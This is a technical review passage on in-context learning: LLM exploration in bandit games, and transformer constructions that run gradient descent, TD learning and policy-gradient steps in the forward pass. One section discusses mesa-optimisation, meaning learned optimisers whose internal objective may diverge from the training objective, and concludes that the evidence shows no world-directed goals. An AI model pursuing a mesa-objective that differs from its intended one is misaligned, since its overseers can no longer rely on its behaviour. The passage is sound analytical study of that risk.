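*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at how Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters fail. With ten arms and 50 rounds, the two larger models tried only 65% of the arms on average, even when they reasoned in writing. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. They mostly stopped trying new arms after ten rounds and stayed with the best of those they had tried.

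The smallest model also tended to copy its history. When the experimenters filled the history with repetitions of one action, it chose that action 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The largest model did so only 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues attribute the copying to pretraining, which is plausible because repeating what came before is often a good way to predict text. Copying may even be reasonable under the prior that text suggests. People who write about their choices usually know something about the options, so an action that keeps coming up is probably a good one. DPT became more cautious for a related reason when it trained on experts' histories. The assumption that past choices were informed is wrong in a bandit game with a random history.

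The models also didn't always act on their own reasoning. Their written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but when it was correct, they still chose the greedy action about 60% of the time. Fine-tuning with rewards made them explore more, though still less than they should have. A posterior sampler's choices follow from its beliefs, so good written beliefs are weak evidence that a model is a posterior sampler.

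### When the labels carry a prior

More recent models do better on simple games. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (*Semantic Bandits*, August 2026) tested Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on three-armed bandits, with prompts that listed each arm's average reward so far. They presented the games as plain bandit problems or set them on a farm or in a clothing shop. They also varied the arms' names, some of which were random strings such as "f4tjo5". In the misleading version, the worst arm was named "Highest" and the best "Lowest".

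The table gives the range of regret across the three settings, where 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst.

| Model | Random names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15–0.16 | 0.71–0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29–0.47 | 0.79–1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.17–0.27 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With random names, Qwen and Gemini did about as well as UCB. This test was easy because the rewards in these games had no noise, so trying each arm once was enough to find the best one. Misleading names made Qwen and OLMo do much worse. Gemini was mostly unaffected, but its regret rose to 0.56 in the clothing games when the names drew on general knowledge about which clothes would suit the customer.

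A Bayesian can reasonably be influenced by the names, although Austin and colleagues treat any such influence as a departure from proper decision-making. Someone who has read a lot of text has good reason to expect an option called "Highest" to pay the most, and would try it first. But these models then kept choosing it. A posterior sampler that gave the other arms a combined 10% chance of including the best one would try one of them within 20 rounds 88% of the time. OLMo's regret of 1.00 in the clothing games means that it chose the worst arm in essentially every round, so if it were a posterior sampler, it would have to be almost certain that the name was accurate.

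The models also explored much more when the rewards were negative, even though the differences between arms were the same. A prior could explain this too. A player who expects positive rewards has reason to think the other arms are better after getting −75, but may be satisfied with 25. As in earlier tests of language models, an unexpected prior can look like faulty updating.

### Building a posterior sampler from model calls

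Another approach is to write posterior sampling into the program around the model. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) split it into three steps, each done by a separate model call. The first keeps a written summary of what the agent knows and how uncertain it is, and updates it after each attempt. The second uses the summary to propose one specific hypothesis. The third chooses the best action as if that hypothesis were true.

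They tried this with GPT-4o on the same five-button problem that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used. They described the prior for each button in words as Beta(1,1), which led the model to keep counts of wins and losses that looked correct. The third call also had little trouble picking the button with the highest proposed rate. The second call, which has to sample, was the weak point.

At temperatures up to 1, the proposed hypothesis often favoured whichever button had won most so far, so the agent was close to greedy. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4o describes distributions much better than it samples from them. If its "samples" from Beta(2,1) and Beta(1,2) are always near 2/3 and 1/3, the agent chooses the first machine every time. At a temperature of 1.2, the choices looked more like Thompson sampling, and regret over 100 rounds was lower than that of an exact Thompson sampler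 with the same prior. That comparison used only 20 games, and a greedier agent can do better in short games.

*A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) reports that other researchers also use temperature in place of posterior uncertainty, and warns that the results can be unstable. The two are different quantities. If an ideal DPT gives the first machine a probability of 5/6, a temperature of 1.2 lowers this to 0.79 and a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 0.96. Only a temperature of 1 gives Thompson sampling. A model that needs a temperature of 1.2 has probabilities that are too concentrated, and a single temperature can correct them in every situation only if they are always too concentrated by the same amount.

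The approach worked better on puzzles. In Wordle, where a player has six attempts to find a five-letter word, the second call only has to propose a word that fits the clues so far. The three-call agent beat the other language-model agents without any instruction to explore. Replacing GPT-4o with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 improved all the agents, but the best of the others with DeepSeek-R1 was still not significantly better than the three-call agent with GPT-4o.

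A stronger model mattered more in a task with random movement, where an agent has to swim up a short river against the current to find a large reward. The three-call agent kept losing reward at a steady rate with GPT-4o, but did about as well as the standard posterior-sampling algorithm with o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. Planning errors returned on a longer river. Arumugam and Griffiths distinguish a language model that implements an algorithm from an algorithm that someone implements with language models. Their agent is the second kind, and it shows that models can carry out the steps of posterior sampling when a program calls for them one at a time. The same models mostly explored less well when given the whole task at once.

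## Can a forward pass run gradient descent or reinforcement learning?

A network's layers could also run a learning algorithm on the data in the prompt, without the kind of program that Arumugam and Griffiths built around their model. Several groups have worked out exactly how a small transformer could do this, first for gradient descent and later for reinforcement learning. In some cases they then trained a network from scratch and found the weights they had predicted. These networks were all trained on regression problems or reinforcement-learning tasks in the form of columns of numbers, not on text.

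### Optimisers that training produces

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimisation in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They count a system as an optimiser if it searches through a space of options, such as outputs or plans, for ones that score highly on an objective the system represents explicitly. The training algorithm is the base optimiser, which searches for weights that do well on a base objective such as log loss. If the resulting network is also an optimiser, it is a mesa-optimiser, and the objective it uses to score its options is its mesa-objective.

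Nobody chooses the mesa-objective directly, so it can differ from the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might have learned to go to doors or to go to red things, and it would behave the same way in those mazes in either case.

Whether a system is an optimiser depends on how it works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the search for a way to do so was done by its designer, not by the cap. Similarly, a network that predicts well from examples in a prompt isn't necessarily a mesa-optimiser. To show that it is one, researchers have to find an optimisation process inside it.

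### One gradient step from one attention layer

Suppose a prompt contains pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ) followed by a new input x, and the task is to predict the matching y. A simple learner would fit a line through the origin, y = wx, by reducing the squared error ½Σ(wxᵢ − yᵢ)². Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

$$w=\eta\sum_i y_i x_i,\qquad \text{prediction}=w\,x=\sum_i \eta\,y_i\,(x_i\,x)$$

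Attention computes a very similar sum. Each earlier position supplies a value, which is the information to pass on, and a key. The current position supplies a query, and the product of key and query determines how much weight the value gets. A standard transformer puts these products through a softmax. Linear attention, a simplification that theorists often use, omits the softmax, so its output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its key–query product. If the value is ηyᵢ, the key is xᵢ and the query is x, this sum equals the prediction above.

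With the points (1,1) and (2,2), a learning rate of 0.1 and a new input of 3, gradient descent gives w = 0.1 × (1 + 4) = 0.5 and a prediction of 1.5. The attention layer also produces 1.5, without storing w, by adding 0.1 × 1 × 3 for the first point and 0.2 × 2 × 3 for the second.

A second layer can take a second step if the first layer also updates the examples. After the first step, the line predicts 0.5 and 1 for the two points, which leaves errors of 0.5 and 1. The first layer can replace the y-values with these errors, and the second layer can apply the same formula. This adds 0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2) = 0.25 to w, as ordinary gradient descent would.

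Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved this equivalence for inputs and outputs of any dimension. To check whether training finds such a solution, they trained a single layer of linear attention on noiseless regression problems with ten-dimensional inputs, drawing a new hidden rule for every problem. The trained layer's predictions, and their sensitivity to changes in the new input, closely matched those of one gradient step with the best learning rate. When the inputs were larger than in training, the trained layer and the gradient step got worse to the same degree.

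They also compared the weights themselves. After correcting for an arbitrary scaling factor, they averaged the trained weights with the weights they had derived by hand, and the averaged network had the same loss as the two original networks. For this very simple network, that is much better evidence than matching outputs.

### When two algorithms agree

The outputs of a Bayesian and a gradient-descent learner can be identical on one prompt and far apart on the next. Suppose w has a bell-curve prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and each y equals wx plus noise with variance 1. The posterior mean of w is then

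$$\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{1+\sum_i x_i^2}$$

After the single point (1,1), the posterior mean is 0.5, and one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.5 gives the same value. Adding the point (2,2) raises the posterior mean to 5/6, or about 0.83, while one gradient step gives 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. A researcher who tested a network only on a prompt containing the first point couldn't tell which method it used.

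Testing more prompts doesn't always show which algorithm a network uses. If the loss also includes a penalty of ½w² for large weights, gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1 on the two points give 0.5, 0.7, 0.78 and 0.81, approaching the posterior mean of 0.83. One deep network could therefore reach the posterior mean by gradient descent, while another could calculate it from the formula. Their outputs would agree on every prompt, so we could distinguish them only by examining their intermediate layers.

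The example also helps explain why a one-layer network learns a gradient step. The posterior mean has the lowest expected squared error, so training pushes the network towards the Bayesian answer. But the formula for the posterior mean divides by a number that changes with the prompt, and one layer of linear attention can only multiply by a fixed learning rate. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that such a layer minimises its training loss on linear regression data by implementing one step of gradient descent. In this case, the gradient step is the best approximation to Bayesian inference that the layer can compute.

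### Deeper networks and sequences

The deeper linear networks that von Oswald and colleagues trained did better than the same number of ordinary gradient descent steps. The researchers could explain this with a variant they call GD++, which also shrinks the inputs in the directions where they vary most, so that later steps make faster progress. After they tuned ten numbers, GD++ matched a five-layer network's behaviour almost perfectly. But averaging the trained weights with the hand-built ones no longer worked, so the evidence for deeper networks is mostly about outputs. The match was good but less close when the networks used softmax attention and the normalisation steps of a standard transformer.

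These experiments also put each x and its y into the same token, which wouldn't happen in ordinary text. When a two-layer network received x and y as separate tokens, its performance matched one gradient step rather than two, apparently because the first layer copied each pair into one place.

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, moved closer to language modelling by training transformers to predict the next item in a sequence. The simplest sequences came from systems in which a hidden matrix determines how each state leads to the next. Every pair of neighbouring states is then an example of what the matrix does, so the sequence supplies its own regression problem. After t states, the proposed mesa-objective for a candidate matrix Φ is

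$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\,\lVert s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2$$

If each token also contains the previous state, one layer of linear attention can take a gradient step on this objective. Further layers can transform the data so that a single gradient step gets close to the regularised least-squares solution, and the result converges to that solution as the number of layers grows. In the two-point example, with the same penalty on large weights, the solution is 5/6, which is the posterior mean, so this mesa-optimiser would produce the posterior mean given enough layers.

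The theory predicts that early layers bring neighbouring states together, and trained transformers with seven softmax layers did this. A linear probe on the first layer's output at position 50 could recover the state at position 49 almost perfectly, but not earlier states. When the network saw only part of each state and so needed a longer history, the probe could recover the last four observations.

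This agrees with the theory but isn't specific to gradient descent, because any method that learns how one state leads to the next has to bring neighbouring states together. The induction heads that Gibson and colleagues found start with the same kind of copying and then only average what followed.

### Do these results apply to language models?

In a workshop version of their 2023 paper *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues report that the learned algorithm could also solve few-shot tasks. They suggest that mesa-optimisation might underlie in-context learning in large language models. There are several reasons to doubt this.

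Most of the exact results depend on linear attention. A single linear attention layer can compute only a narrow class of functions, which includes one gradient step on a linear model, so it's not very surprising that training produces that step. The results get less exact as the networks become more like real language models, and researchers arrived at GD++ by looking for an algorithm that would fit what the trained networks do.

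The tasks also differ. A regression prompt contains all the information needed to solve the problem, and the networks in the 2022 experiments trained only on such prompts. A language model completing "hot → cold, tall → short, early →" relies on having learned in pretraining that "late" is the opposite of "early". The examples mainly indicate that the task is to give opposites rather than, say, French translations. It is hard to say what loss the model would be reducing here by gradient descent, whereas the Bayesian account of identifying a latent task applies naturally.

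The output of any linear attention layer is the query multiplied by a matrix built from the keys and values. One can call that matrix a weight update even if the layer's own weights are random, so the description is evidence of gradient descent only if the matrix is a gradient step on an independently specified loss.

It's also debatable whether the one-layer network is an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. It computes Σxᵢyᵢ, which is the first gradient step for squared error, but it has no separate representation of squared error that someone could swap for a different objective. For absolute error, the first step would depend on the sum of each xᵢ times the sign of yᵢ. With the points (1,1) and (2,2), that sum is 3 instead of 5, and it would stay at 3 if both y-values doubled. A linear layer can't compute signs, so it can't switch to this objective. But an ordinary training script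 also has a fixed loss written into it, and most people would still call it an optimiser, so the requirement that the objective be replaceable seems to be a matter of degree.

Even if the network counts as an optimiser, its objective is only to reduce a predictor's error on the examples in the prompt. That objective does not include the effects of the network's outputs on the world. Hubinger and colleagues were particularly worried about optimisers whose objectives extend to the real world. The regression results count against the idea that an internal optimiser is too complicated for training to find, but they provide no evidence that networks acquire goals.

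### Learning values from rewards

A network that learns from rewards would be closer to policy optimisation. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms begin by estimating the value of each state, usually with later rewards counting for less, by a discount factor γ for each step. Temporal-difference (TD) learning improves these estimates by comparing each one with what happens next. If an agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the TD error is

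$$\delta = r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

When the error is positive, things went better than the estimate V(s) implied, so TD raises V(s). In the linear version, each state has a list of features φ(s), the estimated value is w·φ(s), and the update adds αδφ(s) to w, where α is a step size. This resembles gradient descent on the squared error, but the update treats the target r + γV(s′) as fixed even though it also depends on w.

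*Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with linear attention can perform one TD update in each layer. The prompt has one column for each observed transition, containing the current state's features, the next state's discounted features and, at the bottom, the reward. A final column contains the features of the state whose value the network has to estimate, with zero at the bottom.

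Each layer changes only the bottom numbers. The first layer combines the rewards into an initial estimate of the values and replaces each reward with the TD error under that estimate. The second layer uses those errors to make the next update, and so on. The bottom number of the final column is the negative of the current value estimate for the state in question.

Suppose state A always leads to state B with no reward, and B always leads to the end with a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 0.9 for A and 1 for B. If the step size is large enough to correct each error completely, the calculation goes like this:

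| Layers completed | Value of A | Value of B | TD error from A to B | TD error from B to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each layer carries the reward back by one transition. At this step size, a chain of ten states would need ten layers.

To see whether training finds this solution, Wang, Blaser and colleagues trained transformers to estimate values on random versions of Boyan's chain, a standard test problem. They adjusted the network's weights with TD, which only rewarded good estimates and didn't require the layers to run TD themselves. They didn't fix any of the weights in advance. After 4,000 tasks, the weights of a network that applied the same layer three times closely matched the construction on average over 30 runs, apart from a scaling factor.

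The same kind of network can also run residual gradient, a related algorithm that accounts for the dependence TD ignores, but training led to TD instead. TD emerged only when the tasks were varied enough, and not when either the features or the transition probabilities stayed the same throughout. Task diversity had a similar effect in the regression and Markov-chain experiments.

### Possible, optimal or learned

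Wang, Blaser and colleagues proved that some weights would run TD, but not that those weights minimise the training loss. Even if they do, training may never reach them. The paper's theory of training covers a single layer. It shows that the average update keeps the weights in a certain set once they have entered it, but not that they ever enter it.

*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) studied whether the TD weights minimise a training loss. In May 2026, *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues) extended this work to softmax attention, and *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues) extended it to networks that generate intermediate results. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai),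 from the same month, addressed improving behaviour rather than estimating values.

All these networks were trained on reinforcement-learning tasks, so the results don't directly apply to models trained on text, such as Llama, in which other researchers have found TD-like features. For every row of the table, the researchers proved that suitable weights exist.

| Algorithm in the forward pass | Network | Training signal | Proved to minimise a training loss? | Found by training? |
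|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD (2024) | Linear attention, 1 to 4 layers | TD errors | No | Yes |
| TD (2025) | Linear attention, one layer repeated 30 times | TD errors or observed returns | Yes, as depth goes to infinity | Yes |
| Softmax version of TD (2026) | Softmax attention, one layer repeated 3 times | TD errors | Yes, as context length and then depth go to infinity | Roughly |
| TD in generated steps (2026) | Linear attention, one layer, 16 generated steps | TD errors | Yes, as the number of steps goes to infinity | Yes |
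| SARSA and actor-critic (2026) | Linear attention, one layer | The updates of a teacher algorithm | Yes | Yes, with a proof for nearby starting points |

Wang, Chandra and Zhang proved their minimum for an unusual loss, the size of the average change that training would make to the weights. It is therefore zero wherever training would leave the weights unchanged on average. With the TD weights, the average TD error shrinks in proportion to γ^L, where L is the number of layers. For γ = 0.9 and 30 layers, γ^L is about 0.04. The network's sensitivity to its weights grows more slowly than γ^L shrinks, so the loss goes to zero as layers are added.

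But the loss would also be zero wherever small changes in the network's weights didn't affect its output, even if its estimates were wrong. Reaching zero is therefore weaker evidence of a good solution than it would be for an ordinary prediction loss. The proof also fixes most of the weights at zero and gives the network a list of every state, along with the exact average features of what follows it. An agent learning from experience would have to estimate those averages.

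In experiments that went beyond the proof, they trained some networks with TD and others with Monte Carlo, which uses the rewards that actually followed each state. Both kinds of training led to the same TD weights, so the networks weren't just reproducing the algorithm that trained them.

### Softmax and generated steps

Softmax attention requires a different algorithm. In the version that Xie, Chen and colleagues constructed, a TD error at one state also changes the estimates for other states, in proportion to the attention weights between them. Their proof that the estimates converge requires each state to place more than (1 + γ)/2 of its attention (over 95% when γ is 0.9) on its own earlier appearances.

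The proof that these weights minimise the training loss needs extremely long prompts. One term in the bound on the loss is proportional to

$$\frac{L\,(2+\gamma)^{2L}}{n}$$

where L is the number of layers and n is the number of transitions in the prompt. With γ = 0.9 and 15 layers, the top of this fraction is about 10¹⁵. Real networks may do far better than the bound, but the theorem says little about prompts of realistic length.

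In the softmax experiments, the trained weights had the predicted pattern of signs, and attention concentrated on matching states. The value-update part of the pattern emerged only after attention was fairly concentrated, which fits the condition in the proof. However, the researchers fixed some weights to stop the network overwriting its inputs, and they show the weights from the point in training where the match was best.

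Xie, Chandra and colleagues ran a single layer of linear attention many times. The last column of the prompt contains the current weights of the value estimate. Each forward pass performs one TD update and appends the new weights as another column, which the next pass uses. In the example with states A and B, the network would append (0, 1) and then (0.9, 1).

They call this chain of thought, though the network writes numbers rather than words. The optimisation happens across the generated output rather than within one forward pass, much as posterior sampling can happen across a rollout. This lets a shallow network do what would otherwise take many layers. The error falls by a roughly constant factor with each step until it reaches a floor that only more experience in the prompt would lower.

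This analysis is more realistic than the 2025 one because it uses sampled experience rather than exact averages. Its result about the training loss still covers only the case where most of the weights are fixed and the training data come from one task. However, the predicted pattern also emerged in experiments that used 5,000 tasks and left every weight free.

### From values to actions

Estimating values doesn't by itself change what an agent does. SARSA (short for state, action, reward, state, action) uses TD errors to estimate the value of taking each action in each state, and the agent then mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. In an actor-critic algorithm, the critic estimates values, and the actor is a policy that is updated to make an action more likely if a positive TD error follows it.

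Suppose the actor gives two actions equal probability, and taking the first produces a TD error of 1. If each action has its own score and the step size is 0.2, the update adds 0.1 to the first action's score and subtracts 0.1 from the second's. This raises the probability of the first action from 0.50 to 0.55. The update is policy optimisation in the sense defined at the start.

Liang and Lai proved that one layer of linear attention can perform either update exactly. Given a prompt containing a series of transitions and the current parameters, the layer outputs the new parameters. They also proved that if the tasks are varied enough and training starts close enough to the right weights, gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges to those weights, and the loss shrinks exponentially. The other papers had left this question about training open.

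The guarantee applies to training in which a teacher algorithm supplies the correct update every time, so success is less surprising than in the TD experiments, where the network wasn't given the updates. This training is closer to Algorithm Distillation, except that the network copies the learning algorithm's updates instead of its actions.

In practice, training worked from small random starting values, well outside the conditions of the proof. Liang and Lai trained on 5,000 random tasks with nine states and four actions, after which the important weights matched the construction almost perfectly. On 100 new tasks, the network improved the agent's behaviour about as quickly as the teacher algorithm did. Among the nonlinear networks, a version with one softmax head fell short of the teacher, while one with two heads and a simpler nonlinear function matched it.

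The actor-critic result also depends on the prompt supplying how each parameter affects the probability of the action the agent took. The actor's update requires this information, which is the hardest part for a linear layer to calculate because the policy uses a softmax. When Liang and Lai replaced this information with the raw features of the actions, the network no longer recovered the exact update. The forward pass performs one step of policy optimisation, while a program outside the network prepares the inputs, turns the new parameters into a policy, chooses the actions and collects the next 20 steps of experience.

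## Do pretrained language models learn from rewards in the prompt by an internal update?

Liang and Lai's one-layer network improves a policy because they trained it to output policy updates. Language models pretrained on text get no such training, yet they often do better when a prompt shows their earlier attempts and the rewards for each. They might be running an internal update, but they might also be copying from the prompt or inferring what kind of answer gets a high reward.

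### Improving on scored attempts

In *Large Language Models Can Implement Policy Iteration* (2022), Brooks, Walls and colleagues improved a model's behaviour by adding its experience to the prompt, without changing any weights or showing it an expert's actions. Policy iteration alternates between estimating how good the current policy is and switching to the actions that look best. According to *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026), Brooks and colleagues used separate model calls to imitate the current policy, predict the next state and predict the reward. So the policy iteration took place across many calls, not within one forward pass.

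*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) introduced a simpler loop called OPRO. The prompt lists earlier solutions with their scores, the model proposes new ones, and a program scores them and adds them to the list. The solutions can themselves be prompts. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) studied the method's limits in smaller models over 100 rounds, each of which produced eight new instructions for solving school maths problems.

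In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) tested whether the rewards matter, using tasks such as sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories. The model guessed a category and received a reward that showed only whether the guess was right. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 6.2% to 72.2%. When the researchers removed or inverted the rewards, accuracy hardly rose above its starting level, so the improvement didn't come just from seeing more questions.

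But the successful versions of the method left the wrong guesses out of the prompt. When the prompt contained every guess with its verdict, the models didn't learn effectively, and showing them a random subset of the guesses only partly fixed this. A policy-optimisation algorithm would normally learn from failures too, by making wrong answers less likely. A prompt containing only correct answers is much like an ordinary prompt with worked examples, except that the model found the answers by trial and error. The program that built the prompt therefore did most of the selection by reward.

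*Reward Is Enough* (2025) reports similar improvements with numerical rewards on arithmetic puzzles, creative writing, simulated science experiments and olympiad maths. Performance dropped when the rewards were missing. The paper calls its evidence a "duck test", meaning that the model probably is a reinforcement-learning algorithm because it behaves like one. However, behaviour alone can't establish whether the model is one.

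### When the rewards are wrong

More recent experiments found much less dependence on rewards. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh et al., October 2026) tested Qwen-3.5-9B with 50 attempts at each programming problem. The prompt contained up to ten earlier attempts, each with the share of tests it had passed as its reward. The model did better with this history than without it. It improved almost as much with flipped rewards, random rewards or no rewards, although flipped rewards gave slightly worse results than true ones.

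Kwon and colleagues then gave six models, including GPT-5-mini, five fixed attempts at each problem with true, random or flipped rewards. Of 360 combinations of model and problem, 147 improved with true rewards, and true rewards beat both random and flipped rewards in only 14 of those. However, the study counted ties as insensitivity to reward. If the rewards had no effect and there were no ties, true rewards would beat both by chance in at least a third of the 147 cases, or 49. Ties were therefore probably common, and when a model solves a problem equally well with any rewards, the result doesn't show whether it read them.

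A third experiment measured how much more likely Qwen-3.5-9B was to write an attempt when the prompt already contained it. The table gives the increase in average log-probability per token.

| Rewards in the prompt | Worst attempt | Best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.416 | 0.162 |
| True | 0.360 | 0.173 |
| True, except flipped for this attempt | 0.474 | 0.145 |

Every change is in the direction that reinforcement learning predicts, so the model does respond to rewards. But the worst attempt was much more likely when the prompt showed it with its true, low reward than when the prompt left it out. Kwon and colleagues estimate that adding a reward has at most 14% of the effect of showing the attempt. Comparing true rewards with flipped ones gives a larger figure for the worst attempt, 27%, but copying still has the larger effect.

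The order of the attempts affected the answers more than their rewards did. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised the share of answers that repeated it from 3.0% to 13.2%, whereas altering its reward changed that share by at most 1.4 percentage points. An instruction to try something different had almost no effect.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Monea and colleagues. In the banking task, the reward was the main evidence about whether a guess was right, especially when the categories had meaningless names. A model may be able to judge a program partly by reading it, as a programmer can, so the reward adds less. Kwon and colleagues didn't test models with more than 100 billion parameters or models trained specifically to use rewards in the prompt.

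### How attention could take a policy-gradient step

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, proposed a specific mechanism in July 2026. A policy-gradient method samples some outputs, scores them, and changes the policy to make each output more or less likely in proportion to its score. The basic version is REINFORCE. It usually subtracts the average score first, so that outputs with below-average scores become less likely. For N outputs yᵢ with scores rᵢ, average score r̄ and learning rate η, it changes the weights θ by

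$$\Delta\theta=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i)$$

The attention construction resembles the one for gradient descent on regression problems. Each example is a single vector that contains an output's embedding yᵢ and its score rᵢ. In one layer of linear attention, the keys and queries ignore the embedding and use only the score, so each example's attention weight equals its score. The value is the embedding. If h is the vector from which the model will predict its next output, the layer changes it to

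$$h_{\text{new}}=h+\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i r_i\,y_i$$

This moves h towards the embeddings of high-scoring outputs, which makes the model more likely to produce them.

To compare the two, Kaneko and Baldwin apply REINFORCE to h instead of the weights. Let W be the matrix that the output layer uses to convert h into scores for possible outputs, and let ȳ be the average embedding under the model's current predictions. The update to h is then

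$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)\,W(y_i-\bar y)=\frac{\eta}{N}\,W\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)\,y_i$$

The ȳ term disappears because the centred scores sum to zero. The attention layer therefore performs exactly this update if its input contains centred scores and W is the identity matrix.

Centring the scores can change whether the update makes an output more or less likely. Suppose a model can produce A, B or C, each with probability 1/3 and its own separate direction in h. The prompt gives A a score of 0.9 and B a score of 0.7, and η is 2. With centred scores of 0.1 and −0.1, the probabilities become 0.37 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.33 for C. With the raw scores, they become 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18. B becomes more likely with raw scores, even though its score is below average, because the raw update favours every output in the prompt. Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments used raw scores, so the exact equivalence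 doesn't cover them.

The construction differs from a language model in other ways too. In real text, an output takes up many tokens and its score comes afterwards. Softmax attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't push h away from a bad output. REINFORCE also makes a lasting change to the model's parameters, whereas the attention update lasts only while the examples are in the prompt.

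Kaneko and Baldwin also bound how far one attention update can change the model's predictions, and compare this limit to training methods that deliberately limit the size of each policy update. The bound follows from the limited size of the scores and embeddings. As they acknowledge, the bound doesn't show that the model is balancing reward against a penalty for change.

### What pretrained models do with the scores

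The mathematics shows only that suitable weights exist. Kaneko and Baldwin looked for similar behaviour in real models, using prompts with eight scored outputs and an instruction to produce one with a higher score. The scores came from DROP (reading-comprehension questions) and GSM8K (school maths problems). For each output, they measured how much adding the scored examples to the prompt changed its log-probability.

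The table gives the rank correlation between an output's score and that change, then the average rank correlation between the score and the attention the output received.

| Model | DROP | GSM8K | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

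When the scores were shuffled, the correlations between scores and changes in log-probability fell to between −0.03 and 0.03. Kaneko and Baldwin take this as proof that the models respond to the scores. That follows only if they compared the changes with the original scores, and the paper doesn't make clear whether they did. A model that responds to the scores should also respond to shuffled ones, so its changes should still correlate with the scores in the prompt.

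Position could also explain the positive rank correlations with score, because the prompts listed the examples from the lowest score to the highest. A model that favoured later examples regardless of their scores would produce the same correlations, and Kwon and colleagues found that position can matter a great deal.

The best evidence that the scores matter comes from a control on DROP that left them out. The correlation was 0.06 without scores and 0.63 with scores given as decimals. After ten rounds, accuracy had risen by 0.02 without scores and by 0.19 with them, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the examples were still in ascending order, position alone can't explain the result.

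Kaneko and Baldwin also found attention heads whose key–query products correlated strongly with the scores. Halving the output of these heads reduced the correlation between scores and log-probability changes by 31% to 42%, while halving random heads reduced it by less than 5%. This is causal evidence that the heads contribute to the effect, but it doesn't show that they weight each output by its score and add up the results, as the construction does.

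For a more direct comparison, they trained each model on the same eight outputs with one real REINFORCE step. They then measured the cosine similarity between the vector of eight log-probability changes from training and the corresponding vector from prompting. It was above 0.45 in every case, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

Cosine similarity can be high even if the scores in the prompt have no effect. Suppose prompting raises the log-probability of two outputs by 0.4 each, and a REINFORCE step raises them by 0.1 and 0.3. The cosine is 0.89, because both methods made both outputs more likely. If the REINFORCE step used raw positive scores, a general tendency to copy the prompt could account for much of the similarity. Subtracting each vector's average change before the comparison would remove this problem.

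All five models were instruction-trained or reasoning versions, so these results can't show whether next-token prediction alone produces the behaviour.

### Following a gradient or guessing what scores well

A model could also shift towards high-scoring outputs by inference. Ordinary text includes many ratings, such as review scores and competition results. A model that has learned from such text could treat the scoring rule as a latent task θ, update its beliefs about θ from the examples, and write something that would probably score well:

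$$P(y\mid\text{high score, examples})=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid\text{examples})\,P(y\mid\text{high score},\theta)$$

Suppose the examples with high scores all show their working. A policy-gradient step makes similar outputs more likely. A model that infers the scoring rule also starts showing its working, because it now predicts that this will earn a high score. Both processes change the outputs in the same direction, so the correlations in the table can't distinguish them, though some other measurements could.

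| Change to the prompt | Policy-gradient step | Inferring the scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an output with a low score | Still shifts towards high-scoring outputs | Shifts towards low-scoring outputs |
| Repeat one scored example | Gives that output more influence | Changes little, because a copy adds no evidence |
| Explain the scoring rule fully beforehand | Scores still shift the output | Scores have little further effect |

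The construction could still fit the first test if it let the request reverse the sign of the query. But the network would then be using the scores as information about what to write, which would make the two accounts hard to separate.

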